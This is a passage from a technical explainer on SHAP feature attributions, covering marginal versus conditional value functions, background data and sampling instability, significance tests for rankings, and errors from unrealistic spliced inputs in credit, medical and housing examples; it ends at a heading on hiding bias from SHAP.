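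*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) defines a coalition's value as the best guess someone could make of the model's prediction if they knew only the features in that coalition. If "best" means the smallest average squared error, that guess is the average prediction conditional on the known feature values. For example, someone who knows that an applicant is 22 would guess the applicant's income from the incomes of other 22-year-olds rather than from those of the whole population. On this view, marginal SHAP is a poor estimate of the coalition's value and can be completely wrong when features are strongly dependent.

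They tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the conditional values. With three features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did worse than every method that allowed for dependence once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten features drawn from a skewed distribution, its average error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. Tree SHAP, which was supposed to allow for some dependence, also had an error of 1.18.

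They then tested a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, such as average balances. They sorted these features into twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the twelfth group raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to their method, but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP. The two methods largely agreed on features that were almost independent of the rest, which suggests that dependence caused the disagreement. Nobody knows the exact conditional values for these customers, so the example can't show which explanation was more accurate.

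Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones. They used linear models and took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal SHAP came closer to this than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model that formula is marginal SHAP, just as the "true" values in the experiments by Aas and colleagues were conditional SHAP by definition. Each team showed that the other's method is a poor way to compute the quantity the team itself prefers, so neither set of experiments can settle which quantity is right.

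### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it describes how the model uses its inputs. Conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information. For example, take a model that adds X1, twice X2 and three times X3, and an input where all three are 1 and their averages are 0. Marginal SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3. As the correlation between X2 and X3 approaches 1, conditional SHAP moves towards 1, 2.5 and 2.5, which would rank X2 and X3 equally.

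Their first test used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a model of the risk of default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and then set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable because the model was linear in the log-odds, and for such a model a marginal attribution is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. The test still illustrates that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model doesn't use.

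The second test favoured conditional SHAP. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measured in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a Lasso model to predict it. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones and ignore the others, so it can easily pick the wrong one. Conditional SHAP shares the credit within the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The aim here was to learn about the biology rather than the model. However, marginal SHAP did about as well once they switched to a training method that spreads weight across correlated genes. This alternative took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

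Chen and colleagues also suggest using conditional SHAP to look for hidden bias. They trained a model on a health survey of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added BMI to the features being explained, conditional SHAP gave it credit, although the model had never seen it. An auditor could similarly add race to the explanation of a model that has no column for race. Credit for race would suggest that the predictions vary with it, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the correlations directly can reveal this too. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that, because of the same property, an auditor may conclude that a model uses a protected feature when it does not.

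Marginal SHAP is better for checking whether a lender's formula uses race directly, because a column the model ignores gets exactly zero. But it won't show whether the model sorts people by race through their postcodes. Conditional SHAP may show this, but it can't distinguish a model that uses race from one that uses something correlated with it.

Researchers still disagree about the general case. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) contends that the conditional approach infers causation from correlation and that analysts should avoid it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), much recent work on methods has adopted the marginal rule because of its causal interpretation, but the paper develops statistical tools for the conditional rule. Other researchers would use knowledge of real-world causes to choose the replacement values. For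 instance, if education raises income, fixing someone's education should change the incomes used to replace a missing income, but fixing income should not change the values used to replace missing education. These methods need a diagram of what causes what, which analysts seldom have.

### Do the variants matter to the people who read them?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight variants on people reviewing risk decisions. The researchers were from the University of Porto and Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. Two types of model produced the scores.

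For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and a short text based on them. The layout was always the same, and participants did not know which variant they were seeing. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

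The table gives the results for five of the variants as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across the variants.

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each value from a different row | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Baseline, reference of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
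| Baseline, reference of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No variant reliably improved participants' accuracy, which depended much more on how far off the model's own score was. Conditional SHAP and the baseline of averages made participants markedly more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Marginal SHAP raised confidence by an amount small enough to be due to chance. Participants found the explanations clearest when each missing value came from a different row, even though this rule worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs compared with ordinary marginal SHAP. They found the baseline of zeros most confusing.

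The accuracy figures have standard errors of around 0.2, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from any one variant. The charts also showed approximate attributions, which a neural network estimated to save time. The network identified the correct top feature about 80% of the time for marginal SHAP but only 63% for conditional SHAP. Participants' interpretations of conditional SHAP may therefore partly reflect errors in the estimates.

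## How far do the background data and random sampling change the ranking?

After choosing a value function, an analyst still has to choose which rows the stand-in values come from. In marginal SHAP, the choice of rows can reverse a ranking, even for a model simple enough to check by hand.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a model that adds up four features, so the input (1, 2, 3, 4) gives an output of 10. The table compares a background of a single row of zeros with a background of several rows that average 5 on every feature.

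| Feature | Value | Attribution against zeros | Rank | Attribution against an average of 5 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | +2 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | +3 | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | +4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Both sets of attributions are correct. The model is linear and all its coefficients are 1, so each attribution is the feature's value minus its background average. The attributions sum to +10 from a baseline of 0 with the zero background, and to −10 from a baseline of 20 with the other. If each feature averaged 2.5 in the background, the attributions would be −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, so A and D would tie for first place by absolute value.

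Geada and colleagues' own version of the second background had 100 rows of random values between 0 and 10. It gave −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, because 100 random rows don't average exactly 5. They found these numbers less intuitive than the first set and thought they reflected the model poorly. But that depends on what the reader wants to know. If the question is why this input scored only 10 when typical inputs score about 20, it makes sense to look first at A, which is furthest below its average. The row of zeros works well here only because a zero adds nothing to this model's output, and an analyst with a black box seldom knows of such a value.

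### Common backgrounds

Each of the usual backgrounds suits a different question.

| Background | What the attributions explain |
|---|---|
| One row of zeros | The difference from an input with 0 in every column, which may not describe anybody |
| One row of averages | The difference from an average case, which may be impossible, such as a half-male person |
| Random training rows | The difference from the model's average output for past cases |
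| Cluster centres | Roughly the same difference, using a few rows that summarise the training data |
| One demographic group | The difference from other members of that group |
| Accepted applicants | The gap between a rejected applicant and everyone the lender accepted |
| Nearest accepted applicants | The gap between a rejected applicant and similar people the lender accepted |

Cluster centres come from k-means, an algorithm that sorts the rows into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its average. In their survey, Chen and colleagues recommend cluster centres for small backgrounds because they cover the data better than a few random rows.

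They also give an example of a demographic background, which compares an older man's risk of death only with that of other older men. This could help a doctor who already knows that age raises the risk and wants to know what else is unusual about the patient. But it also removes a feature from the ranking, as a reference person of the applicant's own age does. If every background row is male, a male patient's sex gets an attribution of zero, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would need women in the background.

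Using only accepted applicants as background data can change the sign of an attribution. In the earlier linear model, which adds 0.3 points for each $1,000 of income, an applicant with $50,000 got +3 points because the background average was $40,000. If accepted applicants earned $55,000 on average, the same income would get −1.5 points because it is below their average. A lender that reports only the features that lowered an applicant's score would then list income, which it would have left out with the original background.

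### Counterfactual SHAP

Accepted applicants as a group may have little in common with the rejected applicant. Many may be homeowners with old accounts, for instance, while the rejected applicant has a new account and no mortgage. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2022), Albini, Long and colleagues at J.P. Morgan therefore compare each rejected applicant with the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. They call the method Counterfactual SHAP.

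To measure similarity, they convert every value to its percentile in the training data and add up the differences across features. This puts income in dollars and age in years on the same scale. They then compute ordinary marginal SHAP with the 100 neighbours as the background. Each applicant has a different background, so two applicants' attributions no longer start from the same average.

Counterfactual SHAP also adds an arrow to each feature, because an attribution of −7 for account age does not show the applicant whether the account is too old or too new. The arrow points up if the applicant's value is below the neighbours' average and down if it is above.

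Albini and colleagues tested the method on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, using up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They simulated people changing only the few top-ranked features that counted against them, in the direction of the arrows, until the model's decision flipped. They measured the size of each change as the total number of percentiles moved. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes more often than larger ones when compared with each of three standard backgrounds: the whole training set, cases with the opposite actual outcome, and cases with the opposite prediction.

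This is some evidence that the method suits people who want to reverse a decision, but no real applicants took part. The comparison also favoured Counterfactual SHAP because the standard backgrounds came without personal arrows. For those backgrounds, the simulation used a general direction for each feature, based on correlations in the training data. Part of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may therefore come from the arrows rather than the background.

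Geada and colleagues developed a similar method that generates inputs for which the model's output is close to a chosen value, then uses them as the background. For a model of Californian house prices, they chose the lowest price in the training data. Nearly all the attributions were then positive, and a reader could take them as amounts added to the price of the cheapest homes.

### Differences between runs

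Even if nobody changes the background setting, two runs can produce different rankings. There are three main sources of randomness:

- Coalition sampling: when there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the program tries a random selection.
- Background sampling: the program or the analyst draws a limited number of background rows from a larger table.
- Model training: many training programs start from random values or shuffle the data, so training twice on the same data gives two models that may be equally accurate but treat some applicants differently.

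Sampling coalitions and background data adds error to the explanation of a given model. Retraining creates another model, so the rankings before and after may differ and both be correct. A bank that has to justify a decision only needs to explain the model it used. Changes caused by retraining matter more to a researcher who wants to conclude from a ranking that, say, income is the best predictor of default.

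Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often repeated runs disagree. They used four datasets and five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each case, they ran SHAP five times, each with a different random draw of 100 background rows, and compared every pair of runs. The table shows the results for Kernel SHAP and FT-Transformer, with the trained model held fixed. Two runs count as having the same top three if they share the same three features, in any order.

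| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different first feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where the task is to predict serious late payment within two years, the five runs disagreed on the top feature for 68% of borrowers. On the two small datasets, most changes were in second or third place.

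Hwang and colleagues also checked stability in a common way, by measuring the straight-line distance between two runs' lists of attributions. This check alone would have missed the changes in ranking. Almost no pair of runs was farther apart than a reference level, which came from a simulation that divides a fixed total among the features at random. Rankings can change a lot when attributions change little, because several features may have nearly the same attribution. This probably happened in Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind and many of the attributions were small.

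If two features have attributions of 2.1 and 2.0 points, their order makes little practical difference, and a reader who sees the numbers can treat them as tied. But if the lender passes on only the ranking, or only the top few features, the applicant can't tell which features were nearly tied.

Sometimes the attributions themselves change a lot. For one applicant in German Credit, the model predicted a 94% chance of being a bad risk. The top features were loan amount, existing loans and loan duration in one run, but savings, current account and credit history in another. The table shows the attributions from all five runs in percentage points.

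| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5.5 | 2.8 to 6.5 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account | 5.0 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan amount | 4.2 | 1.8 to 8.8 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 3.8 | 0.5 to 4.7 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 2.0 | 1.5 to 7.0 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.4 | 0.4 to 8.4 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

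This case shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation, but it is extreme. For a typical applicant in the dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but this pattern was sometimes reversed in the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Three of the four datasets have ten features or fewer. For these, Hwang and colleagues' Kernel SHAP runs covered every coalition, so the disagreement should come almost entirely from the background rows. The fourth, German Credit, has 16 features and more than 65,000 coalitions, and each run used at most 1,024 of them. When every run used all 790 training rows as the background, about 9–13% of pairs for the two types of neural network still had a different top three, probably because of coalition sampling.

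Its effect can be much larger when there are many features. In a dataset of 420 heart patients with 278 features, 78–84% of pairs of runs had a different top three, and more than a third had a different first feature. Kernel SHAP was set to select ten features in advance, so each explanation gave all the others an attribution of zero. Only about a third of the features selected in either of two runs were selected in both. When the top three changed, at least one feature in one run's top three usually had an attribution of zero in the other run. Someone who saw only that other run might conclude that the model ignored the feature.

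Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the SHAP settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background data did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. A plausible reason is that models trained on only a few hundred rows vary more from one seed to the next.

Better ways of choosing the 100 rows helped only in some cases. One method, Compress Then Explain, picks rows that together resemble the full dataset. It cut the share of pairs with a different first feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but the share rose slightly on German Credit and Diabetes. Conditional SHAP also varied randomly between runs. On Diabetes, the first feature differed in 5–6% of pairs of runs, compared with 7–9% for marginal SHAP on the same two models.

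Using cluster centres made the results much more consistent across runs, but they often differed from the results based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres had a different top three from the explanation based on all the training rows, compared with 6% of those based on random rows. In 2021, Geada and colleagues had found that 100 cluster centres, 100 random rows and all 16,512 training rows gave very similar attributions for their house-price model, so the size of the problem depends on the data. A cluster centre is an average that may not match any real case. Replacing thousands of varied borrowers with 100 such averages changes the comparison group, and the results are consistent because every run uses nearly the same altered group.

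These experiments probably overstate the instability for a bank that uses tree models. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose methods for every model to keep the comparison fair. The interventional mode of Tree SHAP has no coalition sampling error and is fast enough to allow larger background datasets.

### How many background rows are enough?

No single number of background rows is enough for every ranking, as a rough calculation with the four-feature model shows. If background values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, their standard deviation is about 2.9, and the average of n random rows typically misses the true average by about 2.9/√n, which is 0.58 for 25 rows and 0.29 for 100. With the full background, B and C have attributions of −3 and −2. A random background of 25 rows would put them in the wrong order about 11% of the time, and one of 100 rows less than 1% of the time. If their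 attributions were only 0.2 apart, the order would be wrong about 31% of the time with 100 rows and still about 2.5% of the time with 1,600.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this on a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care, using data from 44,918 hospital admissions. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each one to compute a global ranking over the same 13,476 patients. Increasing the size from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of most features' attributions at least tenfold. This is about what the √n rule predicts, since variance is the square of the typical error.

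The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues used a strict score that equals 1 only if neighbouring features always appear in the same order, and it rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000. A looser score, which only checks whether the same features fall in each quarter of the ranking, rose from 0.87 to 0.92. The top and bottom of the ranking were the most stable, and the second quarter was the least stable. In a fairness audit, a lender might cite a protected feature's place in the middle of the ranking, where exact positions are least reliable.

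The 2026 experiments by Hwang and colleagues also found that larger background samples generally made the rankings for single predictions more stable. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with FT-Transformer, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. In some datasets, though, some intermediate sizes did no better than smaller ones.

The number of explained cases also affects a global ranking, but apparently less. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared global rankings based on 50, 100 and 300 explained cases with one based on up to 600, and found them already stable at the smaller sizes. This is consistent with the intensive-care results, because all the explained cases share one background, and explaining more of them can't correct for an unrepresentative background.

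Many analysts use 100 background rows without choosing to, because of the library limit mentioned earlier. SHAP logs a message when it samples a larger table, but at the "INFO" level, which Python does not normally display. According to the SHAP documentation, 100 is the default for the standard object that holds background data for tables, so users can raise it. The alternative object, which groups related features, has the same limit. The SHAP notes for the 0.53.0 release candidate list no change to the limit.

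Other software has different defaults. If the user supplies no background, the R package *kernelshap* draws 200 rows from the data it is explaining. Two analysts could therefore accept every default and get different rankings for the same prediction of the same model.

Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background rows as computing time allows, if possible the whole training set. Computing time is proportional to the number of rows, so a trial with 100 rows shows how long a larger run would take. Fixing the random seed takes less computing time than adding rows and lets someone else reproduce the result, but it only repeats one draw, so it doesn't show whether another draw would have changed the ranking. It also lets a dishonest analyst try several draws and keep the most convenient one.

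### Testing whether two ranks really differ

Statistical tests can show whether the program has taken enough samples for its ranking to be reliable. Suppose SHAP estimates an attribution of 5.0 points for income and 4.2 for age, each with a standard error of 0.5. Income ranks first, but perhaps only because of random sampling error.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adapted a test that allows for the fact that the analyst picked the leading feature after seeing the results. With only two features, it gives the p-value

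p = 2 × [1 − Φ((a − b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))]

where a and b are the larger and smaller estimates, s_a and s_b are their standard errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For income and age, p is about 0.26, so the order is uncertain. With four times as many samples, the standard errors would halve. If the estimates stayed the same, p would fall to about 0.02, and the analyst could accept the order at the usual 5% level.

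With more features, the test compares the leader with every other feature, using a formula that also accounts for the remaining scores, and keeps the largest p-value. If the leader passes, the procedure moves on to second place and continues until a feature fails. The result is a number K, which can be zero. The order of the top K features is correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Another version checks only whether the right features are in the top K, in any order. Earlier methods corrected for every possible pair of features, which made them so strict that they often couldn't confirm a correct ranking.

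If an analyst keeps sampling and repeats the test until it passes, each attempt adds another chance of passing by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker developed two algorithms that avoid this problem. SPRT-SHAP uses a test designed for repeated checking, while StableSHAP calculates how many more samples it needs to separate features whose attributions are too close to rank. On the Adult dataset, StableSHAP returned a more consistent top five than ordinary sampling did with the same amount of computation. No algorithm can separate two features whose true attributions are equal, however, so an accurate report sometimes has to list them as tied.

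The guarantee covers only the randomness that the standard errors measure. If the program uses the same 100 background rows throughout, the test can confirm the order for those rows, but another 100 might reverse it. A test of a global ranking has the same limitation if all the explained cases share one small background. The test also doesn't cover retraining, and it can't establish whether random past applicants or accepted ones are the right comparison.

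Hwang and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of running SHAP several times with new background rows and reporting the range of each feature's attributions and ranks, as in the German Credit table above. One run on the 9,000 test cases in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Repeated runs on a whole dataset are therefore slow, but each borrower takes only about ten seconds, so a lender could explain one rejection five times in under a minute. Five runs are too few to measure a small risk of reversal, but they would have been enough to show the disagreement over the applicant with the 94% score.

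## What goes wrong when SHAP tests the model on unrealistic inputs?

When features are correlated, marginal SHAP tests the model on some people who couldn't exist, which can put the wrong features at the top of the ranking even when nobody is trying to deceive. Using more background rows makes the ranking more repeatable, but it doesn't make those inputs more realistic.

### Splicing

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) call it splicing when marginal SHAP combines the explained input with a background row. Suppose the applicant is 22, has worked for one year and earns $19,000, while the background row describes a 61-year-old who has worked for 38 years and earns $72,000. Their values can be mixed in six ways.

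| Taken from the applicant | Age | Years in work | Income | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 38 | $72,000 | Impossible |
| Years in work | 61 | 1 | $72,000 | Unusual |
| Income | 61 | 38 | $19,000 | Yes |
| Age, years in work | 22 | 1 | $72,000 | Rare |
| Age, income | 22 | 38 | $19,000 | Impossible |
| Years in work, income | 61 | 1 | $19,000 | Unusual |

The two impossible inputs affect all three attributions. For age and for years in work, comparisons that involve at least one impossible input carry half of the total Shapley weight. For income, they carry a sixth.

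Other feature-importance methods have the same problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, discuss permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much accuracy the model loses. They point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention "impossible data" such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

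### Why accuracy tests don't help

A model can score perfectly on accuracy tests and still have misleading attributions, because those tests use only real cases. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe the extreme case of a model that matches the true function exactly wherever data exist. Even then, the model's marginal attributions can be very different from those of the true function.

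How a model handles unrealistic inputs depends largely on how it learned. Hooker and Mentch simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on the first. The data lay along a diagonal band, which left the corners, where one feature is high and the other low, almost empty. Inside the band, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) correctly ignored the second feature. In the corners, each tree used the average outcome from one end of the band or the other, so the forest's predictions changed with both features. A hundred neural networks trained on this kind of data disagreed with one another much more in the corners than inside the band.

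These errors changed the importance rankings. In a simulation with ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9, both random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same effect on the outcome, and often above a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear models kept the right order because the true relationship was linear, so their predictions stayed accurate outside the data. In a variant of the test, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Hooker and Mentch did not test SHAP, which weights the mixtures differently, so these results show how the error arises but not how large it is in SHAP.

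### Two models that agree on every real case

In the earlier example, two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2, always match, and each is 1 half the time. This example can show exactly how much SHAP's results depend on unrealistic inputs. Suppose a model returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which we'll call a and b, can be anything because those inputs never occur.

To explain the prediction for (1, 1), marginal SHAP needs four values:

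- with no features known, 1/2;
- with only X1 known, (1 + a)/2;
- with only X2 known, (1 + b)/2;
- with both known, 1.

Averaging over the two orders gives X1 an attribution of (1 + a − b)/4 and X2 an attribution of (1 − a + b)/4. The real data determine their sum, which is always 1/2. But the difference between them is (a − b)/2, which depends only on the two inputs that never occur. X1 ranks first if a is larger than b, and X2 does if b is larger.

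| Model | a | b | Attribution of X1 | Attribution of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return X1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Return X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Return 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Return 3 × X1 − 2 × X2 | 3 | −2 | 3/2 | −1 |

All four models have the same accuracy on any set of real cases, and a lender would make the same decisions with each of them. Even a model that gives every real person the same score can have large attributions. If it returns 0 for every real person and 100 for the unrealistic input (1, 0), X1 gets +25 and X2 gets −25.

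Marginal SHAP can give different attributions for two models that make almost the same predictions, even when the related features don't match perfectly. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which X1 and X2 are slightly noisy measurements of the same quantity and X3 is unrelated. The models X1 + X2 + X3 and 2 × X1 + X3 then make almost the same predictions. If every feature averages 0 and a person has a value of 1 on each, the marginal attributions for X1, X2 and X3 are 1, 1 and 1 in the first model but 2, 0 and 1 in the second. Reducing the noise brings the predictions closer together but leaves this gap in the attributions. The conditional attributions are close to 1, 1 and 1 for both models.

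Frye and colleagues argue that this freedom exists whenever the features are tied together. Suppose a credit file lists debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. A model can use the ratio column, calculate the ratio from the other two columns, or blend the two methods without changing any real applicant's score. In general, if n features depend on only d underlying quantities, every real case satisfies n − d equations. Each equation can be written as an expression that equals zero for real cases, so adding any multiple of that expression to any of the model's n inputs leaves its real predictions unchanged. There are therefore n × (n − d) independent ways to rewrite the formula, or 300 with 20 features and five underlying quantities. Real measurements contain noise, so the rewritten formulas agree only approximately.

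Training produces one of these formulas, and which one can depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained gradient boosting models with different random seeds and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking can be both stable across models and faithful to each one when equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders. They stress that SHAP is correct for each individual model. Unrealistic inputs may explain only part of the 68%, since the paper's sample code uses path-dependent Tree SHAP, whose results also depend on how the trees are arranged.

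### An outlier detector with known answers

Frye and colleagues measured how often marginal SHAP gives a wrong explanation, using synthetic data with known correct explanations. Each dataset had 10,000 rows and 20 features. For each normal row, they picked 0 or 1 at random and set all 20 features to that number plus a little noise. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features had the opposite number from the other fifteen, so the correct explanation for every outlier is features 1 to 5.

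Researchers trained an isolation forest, an outlier detector made of random decision trees, on each of eight datasets with different amounts of noise. Every forest was 100% accurate. They then explained the forests' outputs with marginal and conditional SHAP, counting an explanation as correct only if features 1 to 5 had the five largest attributions. The share of marginal explanations that were wrong was a quarter with the least noise (a standard deviation of 0.01) and two thirds with the most (0.15). For one outlier, marginal SHAP ranked feature 7 above features 2, 4 and 5. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate across the whole range of noise levels.

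Splicing explains these errors. Take an outlier whose first five features are near 1 and whose other fifteen are near 0. If only features 6 to 15 are known, marginal SHAP fills in the other ten from background rows. In about half of those rows every feature is near 1, so the spliced input has ten values near 0 and ten near 1, which is even stranger than a real outlier. The detector can therefore flag it before any of the first five features is known.

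If all fifteen normal features are known, the same background rows produce an almost exact copy of the outlier. Adding the five features that make it an outlier then changes almost nothing, so they get too little credit. Frye and colleagues plotted the detector's outputs and confirmed that splicing was creating outliers. For coalitions without the first five features, the outputs looked like those for normal rows under conditional SHAP but not under marginal SHAP.

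The test was strict because a single misplaced feature made an explanation wrong. A random ranking would pass only about once in 15,500 tries, so the marginal attributions still contained a lot of correct information. The features were also much more strongly correlated than in most credit data, and Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution that conditional SHAP needs, which is unknown to analysts working with real data. Still, a fraud investigator who looked only at the top five features would often have checked at least one wrong feature, even though the detector never made a mistake.

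### Abalone and Boston houses

Frye and colleagues also found a problem in real data on abalone, a type of shellfish. They trained a neural network to classify each animal as younger or older than the median age from eight features, including four weights and three lengths. It was 78% accurate on test data. Large abalone tend to be large on all seven of these measurements, so combining some measurements from a large animal with others from a small one gives unrealistic proportions.

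To get a global attribution for each feature, they averaged its signed attributions towards the correct class. These averages add up to the model's accuracy above a baseline, with accuracy calculated from the predicted probabilities, so each average should be that feature's contribution to the accuracy. Conditional SHAP gave every feature a positive value, but marginal SHAP gave one feature a large negative value, as if the network would do better without it. The usual global ranking ignores signs, so it would have ranked this feature high and hidden the warning.

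Borgonovo and colleagues found a more extreme case in the Boston Housing data, which cover 506 neighbourhoods and give house values in thousands of dollars. Their most accurate model was a linear regression with terms for every pair of features. It explained about 92% of the variation in the test data, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. One neighbourhood had an actual value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, but SHAP gave its property-tax rate an attribution of +448.

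To find out why, Borgonovo and colleagues plotted all the predictions used to compute this attribution. Several were far outside the range of real house values, including one near −1,000, or minus a million dollars. Across the dataset, the attributions for access to highways went as low as −400, so very large positive and negative attributions had to cancel out to give an ordinary prediction.

Unrealistic inputs had little effect on the results for the neural network and the random forest. The forest's predictions are averages of house values in the training data, so it can't predict −1,000 for any input. This limits the size of the errors but doesn't guarantee the right ranking. The isolation forest in the outlier test was also made of trees.

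### When a user wants to know about the function itself

These attributions are calculated correctly. The Boston regression does return −1,000 for a certain mixture of neighbourhoods, and marginal SHAP measures each input's effect on the regression's output. According to Janzing and colleagues, an attribution should measure this effect.

A medical example shows the strength of this defence. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill and half receive intensive treatment, and 80% of patients are either severe cases with intensive treatment or mild cases with light treatment. A model predicts these risks of death:

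| | Light treatment | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 20% | 10% |
| Severe illness | 90% | 80% |

The model's average predicted risk is 50%, and it predicts a risk 10 points lower with intensive treatment, whether the illness is mild or severe. For a severely ill patient who receives intensive treatment, marginal SHAP gives severity +35 points and treatment −5. Conditional SHAP gives severity +23 and treatment +7. Treatment gets a positive number because patients who receive it tend to be sicker, but a doctor could easily conclude that treatment raises the predicted risk.

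Frye and colleagues used a similar case as evidence against marginal SHAP. Because the sickest patients receive the most treatment and also die most often, treatment's global attribution towards the correct outcome is negative. But the negative sign reflects a real feature of the model, which predicts that treatment lowers the risk. All four input combinations are also realistic here, so the model had data on each of them. A negative value like the one for abalone therefore does not prove an error on its own. It could come from meaningless outputs for impossible animals, or from a network that sensibly weighs one measurement against another.

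Marginal SHAP is a reasonable choice for a developer who wants to know what the code does with each column, including when a typing error gives a 22-year-old 38 years of work experience. It also suits a lender that must explain the formula it used. Chen and colleagues think most uses of explainable AI are of this kind, though they acknowledge the objection about impossible data points. Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover, also recommend marginal attributions when the model itself needs explaining. But they warn that the explanations can change substantially when a lender retrains its model, even if the predictions hardly change.

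Frye and colleagues reply that splicing is a poor way to study even the function itself. A developer studying how a model handles unusual inputs would choose them deliberately and look at each output. Marginal SHAP uses whatever mixtures the background data produce, then averages the results with those for realistic inputs. In the Boston case, the attribution of +448 showed that something was wrong, but Borgonovo and colleagues had to look at the individual predictions to find out what.

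The defence is weakest when the user cares about decisions on real people. Learning how the model would score a 22-year-old with 38 years of experience doesn't help a rejected applicant, and it can mislead an auditor, especially if someone has built the model to exploit SHAP's use of such inputs. Taufiq and colleagues' alternative, ManifoldShap, keeps the marginal rule but leaves out the unrealistic mixtures.

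## Can a biased model be built so that SHAP does not show the bias?

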